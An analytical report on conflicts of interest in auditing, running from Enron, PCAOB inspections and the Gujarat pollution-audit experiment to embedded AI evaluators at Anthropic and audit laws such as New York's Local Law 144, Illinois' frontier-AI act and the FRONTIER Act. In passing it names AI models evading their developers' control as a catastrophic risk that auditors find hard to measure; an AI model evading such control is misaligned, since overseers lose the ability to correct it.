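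Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 staff.

Defenders of the client-pays system argue that auditors protect their reputations because nobody would pay for a discredited firm's opinion. Andersen had strong reason to protect its reputation, since Enron supplied less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit and his Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

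### How the PCAOB checks auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying their own auditors but moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling bookkeeping, internal audit and several other services to the companies they audit. The partner leading an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit at that firm within the previous year.

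The Act also created the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of its work, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, then read the working papers and question the audit team.

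The inspectors found at least one fault that left the auditor without sufficient evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms in the United States, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors pick risky audits, so these figures overstate how common such faults are across all audits. An opinion can also be correct even if the evidence for it was insufficient. The rates are high for a profession that had been under inspection for two decades, though they don't measure how much worse its work would have been without inspection.

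Some governments used to block PCAOB inspections of their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016) found that, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in controls and more often warned that a client might fail. The countries differed in other ways, but this is better evidence that inspection helps than the deficiency rates are.

An inspection works less well if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will read. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. Its employees then revised some of the working papers for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

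### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under a scheme that began with a court order in 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had several parts:

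- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff measured a random sample of the plants again, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, part of the auditor's pay depended on how closely the audit readings matched those repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors had picked a number that passed. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

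The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so an honest report of a serious violation had consequences.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

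The researchers introduced the parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have failed on its own, since an unchecked auditor can save money by inventing readings. If the penalties were large, repeat measurements alone might have been enough. The higher fee may also have mattered, because an auditor who cannot afford to take a measurement will be tempted to make one up. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state in 2015.

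In a much larger study of nearly 17,000 factory audits in global supply chains, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) also found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, and when one of the auditors had visited the factory before. The auditors were not assigned at random, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern.

### Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies

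AI auditing mostly resembles Gujarat's old system, because the developer or vendor usually chooses the auditor and often pays. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that frontier developers work more closely with outside evaluators. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the essay as a three-step plan to slow AI development. Companies would first admit permanent outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards, and finally those countries' governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

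*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. He cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. But according to Krywko, Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. "Proprietary" could cover almost anything a company has not published. Unfavourable findings will often rest on such information, so Anthropic could leave a finding in place and remove the evidence for it.

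### Payment, staff and scarce expertise

Six days later, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

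On the same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, and Accenture does not appear to meet it. Some signatories run evaluation organisations that compete for this work, but the condition is similar to the American rules for financial auditors.

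Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. Faculty could still depend heavily on the money, as Andersen's Houston office did on Enron.

METR has fewer financial ties. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic but accepted free tokens, the units developers use to charge for their models. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It can afford to refuse fees because it has other funding, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026.

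| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public company's accounts | The company's independent directors | The company | The PCAOB |
| Gujarat plant, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a routine |
| Gujarat plant, reformed system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Technical staff, who measure again |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's own funders | No outside inspector |
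| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside inspector |

Staff who move between developers and evaluators create another conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Evaluators can't easily avoid such cases by hiring people with no links to the industry, because most people who understand how to train a frontier model learned it at a frontier developer. These developers can also usually pay them more than evaluators can.

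Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. This is too strict, since one engineer can often review the work of several others. But AI audit teams are small. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, or about 1,100 hours. Price, Waterhouse spent 21,000 hours on McKesson's accounts in 1937 and still missed the fraud. METR had a narrower question, but Anthropic's staff know far more about the subject than any outsider can learn in 11 weeks.

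### Cultural capture

Edwards told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which examiners come to share the outlook of the people they examine. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends.

Amodei's banking precedent gives these objections some support. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, and one interviewee had seen the capture begin within three weeks on the job. Yet an auditor who stays outside has trouble learning how managers make decisions. Regularly rotating evaluators between companies would reduce the risk of capture, but each newcomer would need time to learn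 how the company works.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That conclusion goes too far, because METR has several times published disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports, though readers cannot know what criticism it may have softened or left out.

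The embedded evaluators also lack a bank supervisor's powers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story, gives the views of Julie Andersen Hill, a law dean who specialises in bank regulation. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thinks the evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Albert Ziegler, whose team tests unreleased models at the security company XBOW, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but said they can force a developer to make an informed decision before release.

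### What Anthropic has redacted

By mid-October, Anthropic was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as well as METR and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others. On 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, METR had begun assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so the assessment was not purely a result of his commitment. It is still the fullest published example of how his terms might work.

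Under the agreement, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a finding depended significantly on redacted information. It published some conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

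A company can also limit an audit without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic ended this check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, but a reader cannot tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

Anthropic's argument that the redacted details could help its competitors is serious because publishing them could increase the risk METR was studying. It is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not necessarily from every independent reader.

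Anthropic and the British Parliament disagreed over that distinction. A House of Commons committee asked the company for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a reply dated 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". On the same day, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity did not rule out private disclosure to Parliament.

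Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Financial auditors also keep their working papers from the public, but PCAOB inspectors can read the evidence behind the short opinion that investors see. This suggests that redaction could be tolerable if an independent inspector could read everything. In this case, nobody outside METR and Anthropic could do so.

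Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for much more publication. An inspector can check whether accountants followed settled methods, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims about this that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can debate it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims. This would help if developers made precise claims, but an inspector who had only the evaluator's opinion would still need to judge the method.

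### Remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and every audit report should say who chose and paid the auditor. But disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest and can worsen its effects. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

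A cooling-off period would stop evaluators from joining a developer soon after examining it. One year seems reasonable for people who lead an assessment. A five-year ban on working for any frontier developer would give stronger protection, but it might deter many qualified people from becoming evaluators.

With pooled funding, developers would not pay their evaluators directly. They could pay a levy in proportion to their spending on computing, and an independent body could use it to pay evaluators. Evaluators would still have a reason to please developers if each developer could choose its own evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure that evaluators have funding, but it leaves developers to hire them.

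Gujarat had a market in pollution audits that rewarded auditors for false readings. The proposed US FRONTIER Act, which a commentary in Fortune (2026) praises for creating a market in independent verification, could have the same weakness.

Assigning auditors would address this problem directly, but only if there are enough auditors to choose from. An agency could randomly assign auditors for hiring tools now, because many firms can calculate selection rates. But few organisations can assess a frontier model, and a developer might have good security reasons to object to one of them. For these models, the agency could offer three qualified evaluators, let the developer reject one, and choose between the other two at random.

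Accreditation is a formal check that an auditor is competent and impartial. An accreditation body examines the auditor's procedures and staff, and may watch them carry out an audit. Auditors usually pay the body that accredits them, which can create the same conflict of interest as when companies pay their own auditors. EU law limits the problem by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which cannot operate for profit. For AI auditors, California has provided for a registry and Illinois has adopted conflict-of-interest rules. Accreditation is easier to justify for tests with agreed methods than for assessments of catastrophic risk, where nobody yet knows which methods a competent evaluator should use.

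A body that audits the auditors could do more than accreditation because it would examine finished work. For a hiring tool, it could rerun a random sample of tests, much as the Gujarat staff took repeat measurements. For a frontier model, its inspectors could read the redacted evidence, ask evaluators what the company had refused to show them, and publish their own view of whether the conclusions were justified. The inspectors would need security clearances and technical knowledge, so the body would have to hire from the same small group of experts. But a few inspectors could check a sample of every evaluator's work, which would take fewer experts than a second full audit of every developer.

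## What the audit laws require and what they have produced

Frontier developers have mostly negotiated the terms of their own audits. Lawmakers have started to make some examinations compulsory, but the schemes differ in whom they cover and in whether anyone tests the technology:

| Scheme | Who is examined | Who does the examining | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An independent auditor | Technology-focused |
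| Digital Services Act, EU | The largest online platforms and search engines | An auditor the platform hires | Mostly process-oriented |
| AI Act, EU | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Often the maker, sometimes an outside body | Mixed |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | Frontier developers with high revenue | A third party the developer hires | Mostly process-oriented |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six technology companies | An external auditor each company hires | Not yet specified |
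| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Frontier developers that spend heavily on AI | A third party and, for the biggest, a licensed verifier | Process-oriented audit, mixed verification |

### New York City: a number to publish, but no pass mark

Local Law 144 covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. *The argument for holistic AI audits* explains that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines the measures of bias. The auditor uses the impact ratio to compare success rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and repeats the comparison for combinations such as Black women.

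Comparing combinations of sex and race can reveal gaps that do not appear in separate comparisons. Suppose a tool selects 40% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 40% of Black women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The selection rate is 35% for men and for women, and 35% for Black and for white applicants, so both separate comparisons give a ratio of 1. But the ratio for white women and for Black men is 0.75 (30% divided by 40%).

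Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied as fully as one that publishes 0.95, although the first may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The city can fine an employer for using a tool without an audit, but not for a poor result. Any pressure to fix the tool has to come from the applicants, journalists and lawyers who read the summary.

An employer can also achieve a good impact ratio by an illegal method. Suppose the hiring tool first passes 30% of men and 21% of women, and the employer then adds points to every woman's score until the tool passes 30% of both. The impact ratio rises to 1, but, as *The argument for holistic AI audits* points out, the federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits changing scores based on characteristics such as sex. The final decisions alone would give an auditor no reason to object, but asking the vendor's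 engineers how the tool turns a CV into a decision would probably reveal the added points.

Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it weighs the tool's score and the interview equally can treat the tool as exempt without telling anyone.

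This makes compliance very hard to measure. *Null Compliance* looked at 391 employers and found published audits for only a small minority. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because they may not have used automated tools or may have considered theirs exempt. An outsider cannot tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a review. The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can't complain about software if they don't know it rejected them. Employers have to tell applicants that they use a tool, but an employer that ignores the audit requirement may well ignore the notice requirement too.

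Published audits are also a poor guide to how common bias is, because employers with bad results have more reason to decide that they are exempt. Suppose 100 employers each use one hiring tool, and 20 of the tools have ratios below 0.8. If 15 of the employers using those 20 tools and 40 of the other 80 employers claim an exemption, 45 publish audits, and only five of these show a ratio below 0.8. A reader of the audits would conclude that 11% of the tools have ratios that low, when the true figure is 20%.

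The city could reduce both problems without new test methods. It could write to a random sample of employers each year, ask which hiring software they use, and require a written reason for every claimed exemption.

### The Digital Services Act: auditing a platform's procedures

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. These same services must share data with researchers under Article 40. The auditor examines whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks its service creates for society, taking measures to reduce them, and giving users a way to appeal when it removes their posts. The audit also covers any voluntary codes of conduct the platform has joined. The European Commission published detailed rules and report templates for these audits in October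 2023.

Suppose a video platform identifies a risk that its software recommends self-harm videos to teenagers, and decides to rank those videos lower. The auditor can check whether the platform assessed the risk properly, who approved the measure, and whether engineers switched it on. The auditor might also learn that engineers had proposed a stronger measure and that managers rejected it because teenagers would watch fewer videos. An auditor under New York's law would not see this kind of evidence.

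But the platform's measure may not work. *The argument for holistic AI audits* notes that the Act does not require auditors to examine outputs in the way Local Law 144 does, so an audit could miss that a well-meant safeguard has no effect. It also criticises the lack of suitable baselines. An auditor who does not know how often teenagers saw self-harm videos last year cannot easily tell whether this year's measures improved anything. The auditor could set up accounts that pose as 14-year-olds and count how many such videos are recommended to them before and after the change.

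Another difficulty is that the Act requires measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Like "appropriate" accuracy in the AI Act, this phrase is too vague to audit against until somebody defines it, and a platform that supplies the definition is partly setting the standard for its own audit.

The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report. Unless the opinion is fully positive, it must also publish a response that explains how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. Before the Commission can fine a platform that received a negative opinion, it has to investigate and establish a breach itself.

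Several of the first published audits ended in negative opinions. Under the Commission's rules, one failed duty is enough to make the whole opinion negative, so a platform that published one report late could receive the same opinion as one that ignored a serious danger to children. The rules have no equivalent of the financial auditor's qualified opinion, and readers have to look at the conclusion on each duty to see the difference.

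### The EU AI Act: makers often assess themselves

The AI Act uses conformity assessment, which the EU already applied to products such as machinery and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the maker must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the maker assesses its own compliance. The vendor of a hiring tool checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product, and registers it in a public EU database. No outsider has to examine the tool first, so an employer cannot infer from the CE mark that anyone independent has tested it.

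Two groups of products can need an outside examiner, which EU law calls a notified body. This is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess a certain type of product.

- **Biometric systems**, such as software that identifies people by their faces. The maker can assess its own system only if it has fully applied European standards that the Commission recognises, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body. Because European standards bodies missed their deadline, makers may have no complete set of standards to apply.
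- **Products that already need outside approval**, such as many medical devices. The notified body that assesses the device checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure.

A notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation, returns for regular audits, and can run its own tests if the maker's evidence is not good enough. The outside route is therefore a mixed scheme, covering both the organisation and the technology. The maker's self-assessment covers the same two subjects but lacks the independence of an audit.

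Most outside checks of self-assessed products happen after they go on sale. National authorities can demand the documentation, order the maker to correct or withdraw the system, and impose fines. A maker needs a new assessment after a substantial change to the system, but changes planned and documented in the original assessment do not count. A vendor that retrains its hiring tool every month could therefore go a long time without a new assessment if it had described the retraining in advance.

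Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and there may not be enough qualified bodies to examine every high-risk system. Self-assessment is easiest to defend where an authority could later expose a false declaration with a simple test. For example, an authority could buy access to the hiring tool and submit paired CVs. It would have more trouble checking a vendor's declaration of adequate human oversight, because oversight depends on how each employer uses the tool. By contrast, Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment, according to Cooley, an American law firm.

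The Act's duties start in stages. The European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems after work on the supporting standards fell behind, so makers and buyers need to check the current start date for their type of product. The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate rules, which include the code of practice on evaluations, and do not go through conformity assessment.

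### Illinois: a yearly audit of frontier developers

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. California and New York already required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but did not require outside audits.

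The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover discrimination by a hiring tool, even on a large scale.

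From 1 January 2028, each of these developers has to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. From the same date, the developer has to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

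The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power;
- the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have.

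The lead auditor has to sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add extra safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a test of biological-weapons knowledge, and a new model scores 64%. The auditor checks whether the developer added the safeguards before release, much as a financial auditor tests a control. If the model had scored 58%, the developer could have released it without them and still complied. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether 60% is a sensible threshold or whether the test measures the danger well.

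The audit could also extend to what the developer says about catastrophic risk, because it covers compliance with all of section 10 of the Act, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements on the subject. If a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, an auditor who takes this provision seriously may have to examine the evidence for that claim and perhaps rerun some of the tests. The Act exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong.

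The audit is also limited to section 10 of the Act, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations generally. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in section 15, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state. The auditor can check the developer's internal procedure for responding to incidents, because the framework has to include one. Yet under section 17, a federal law can replace the Illinois requirements only if it requires audits of incident reporting as well as of risk assessments.

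The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff, so an uncooperative developer could argue that it had to provide only the documents.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Illinois General Assembly did not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the law excludes a consulting firm with a large contract from the developer or an evaluator that accepts free use of the developer's models.

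The state's own access to the results is limited. If the agency or the attorney general asks for the audit report, the developer has to provide it but can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify each type of redaction. The Act doesn't require anyone to compare the redacted report with the full one, though the attorney general could probably obtain more in a lawsuit.

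A critical audit does not bring an automatic penalty, and only the attorney general can sue. Under the Act, violations that carry a civil penalty include failing to have the audit done, publishing a report that does not meet the requirements, and breaking the developer's own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those sums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold. They are trivial for the largest developers, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

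A finding could still cost a developer more than the penalty. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could expose gaps between policy and practice, which could guide regulators and serve as evidence in lawsuits. It advises developers to consider the role of legal privilege. Such audits are meant partly to expose problems to the public, but a developer that fears lawsuits may write less down, leaving the auditor less to examine.

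Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Act. The first audits may have little history to examine, because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day. Developers that already follow published frameworks under the California and New York laws will have older records. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports could appear well into 2028 or later.

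### California and Virginia: rules for auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. Lawmakers there enacted two measures in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which check whether developers manage their risks properly. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. The coalition campaigned for rules of this kind and testified on both bills, so it is not a neutral source on how well the laws will work.

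As the coalition describes them, neither measure requires a developer to hire an auditor, but both could improve audits. Illinois requires its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for judging whether a frontier developer has its catastrophic risks under control. If California's working groups write useful ones, auditors in Illinois could adopt them. A registry alone achieves less, because it lists who is allowed to audit without showing how well they do it.

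Virginia's legislature has directed a state commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it would involve internal risk reviews and external auditors. The companies had announced no deadlines or means of enforcement.

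The deadlines followed in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to do:

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
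| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping its promises |

The companies have promised to hire auditors a month before the companies have to finish the standards for their controls. An auditor hired that early may help write the standards and would later have to judge the company against them. The commitments do not say what the auditors will examine or when the auditors have to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a single narrow test.

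The accord has the advantage of starting a year earlier than the Illinois Act. It also includes Nvidia, whose main business is chips. If the six companies publish their auditors' contracts and criteria, outsiders will be able to judge in early 2027 whether the promise was serious; otherwise, they will know only that the companies have hired auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act: judging whether the safeguards are good enough

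The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require more than any of these American schemes. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still in committee in September. That month OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

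The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate examinations. A "large" developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published framework, with a report much like the one Illinois requires. A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A start-up with little revenue but high spending could therefore be covered by the federal bill but not by the Illinois Act. The bill would give the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents.

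A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. The verifier would need a licence from a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

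The verifier would have to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, a judgment an auditor in Illinois can avoid. In the example of the 60% threshold, the verifier could conclude that 60% is too high or the test too easy. Each verifier would propose its own methods and measures in its licence application, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. The verifier would therefore set the criteria, with government approval, rather than the company under examination.

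The bill defines safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The two sides balance at a probability of 2% a year:

0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion

A verifier who puts the probability at 0.5% would expect losses of $5 billion a year and accept the safeguards, while one who puts it at 5% would expect losses of $50 billion and reject them. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to say who is right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI systems "an open technical and policy challenge" and notes there is little agreement even about the main risks.

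The definition also allows some risks that would be cheap to reduce. Suppose the 0.5% estimate is correct, and a safeguard costing $10 million a year would halve the probability. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $2.5 billion a year, but the developer could leave it out because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk. Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" rule would require an offshore operator to add a comparable safeguard.

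The bill is meant to make verifiers careful. The Under Secretary would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and been ignored. This gives the verifier a reason to report problems even though the developer is its client. But the verifier might also protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones hard to spot. And because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier might keep its licence for many years.

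Unlike the other American schemes, the bill would let an outside finding lead directly to an order stopping a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and then for up to 90 days under a final one. Renewing the final order would require a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court.

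The penalties are also much larger than in Illinois. A developer that broke the audit or verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and one that violated an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own new duties on developers in this area, including third-party audits. Rep. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill in its current form before 2028, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

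## Combining both kinds of audit and stating how sure the result is

New York's law calls for a test of the tool, while the Illinois Act mostly calls for an audit of the developer. An auditor who does both has to decide what to report when the findings conflict. The auditor also has to tell readers how strong the evidence is and when to stop relying on it.

### Two hiring tools with opposite faults

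Suppose an employer asks an auditor to check two CV-screening tools from different vendors against the same two criteria. The impact ratio for women must be at least 0.8, and the vendor must retest the tool after every update. The current version of each tool has screened 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

Tool A passed 300 of the men and 285 of the women, so its ratio is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.09. But the vendor updates the tool every month, and the auditor finds no test results for last year's 12 updates. The engineers and the compliance team each thought the other ran the tests. If each update has a 5% chance of pushing the ratio below 0.8, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the next 12 will.

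The vendor of tool B tests every version, and minutes show that the manager in charge blocked a release last autumn. But tool B passed 300 men and only 180 women, a ratio of 0.60, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.71. The auditor finds that the tool marks down people who have had career breaks, and more of the women have had them. The vendor uses only paired tests, which cannot detect this fault.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
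|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | Met | Not met |
| New test after every update | Not met | Met |
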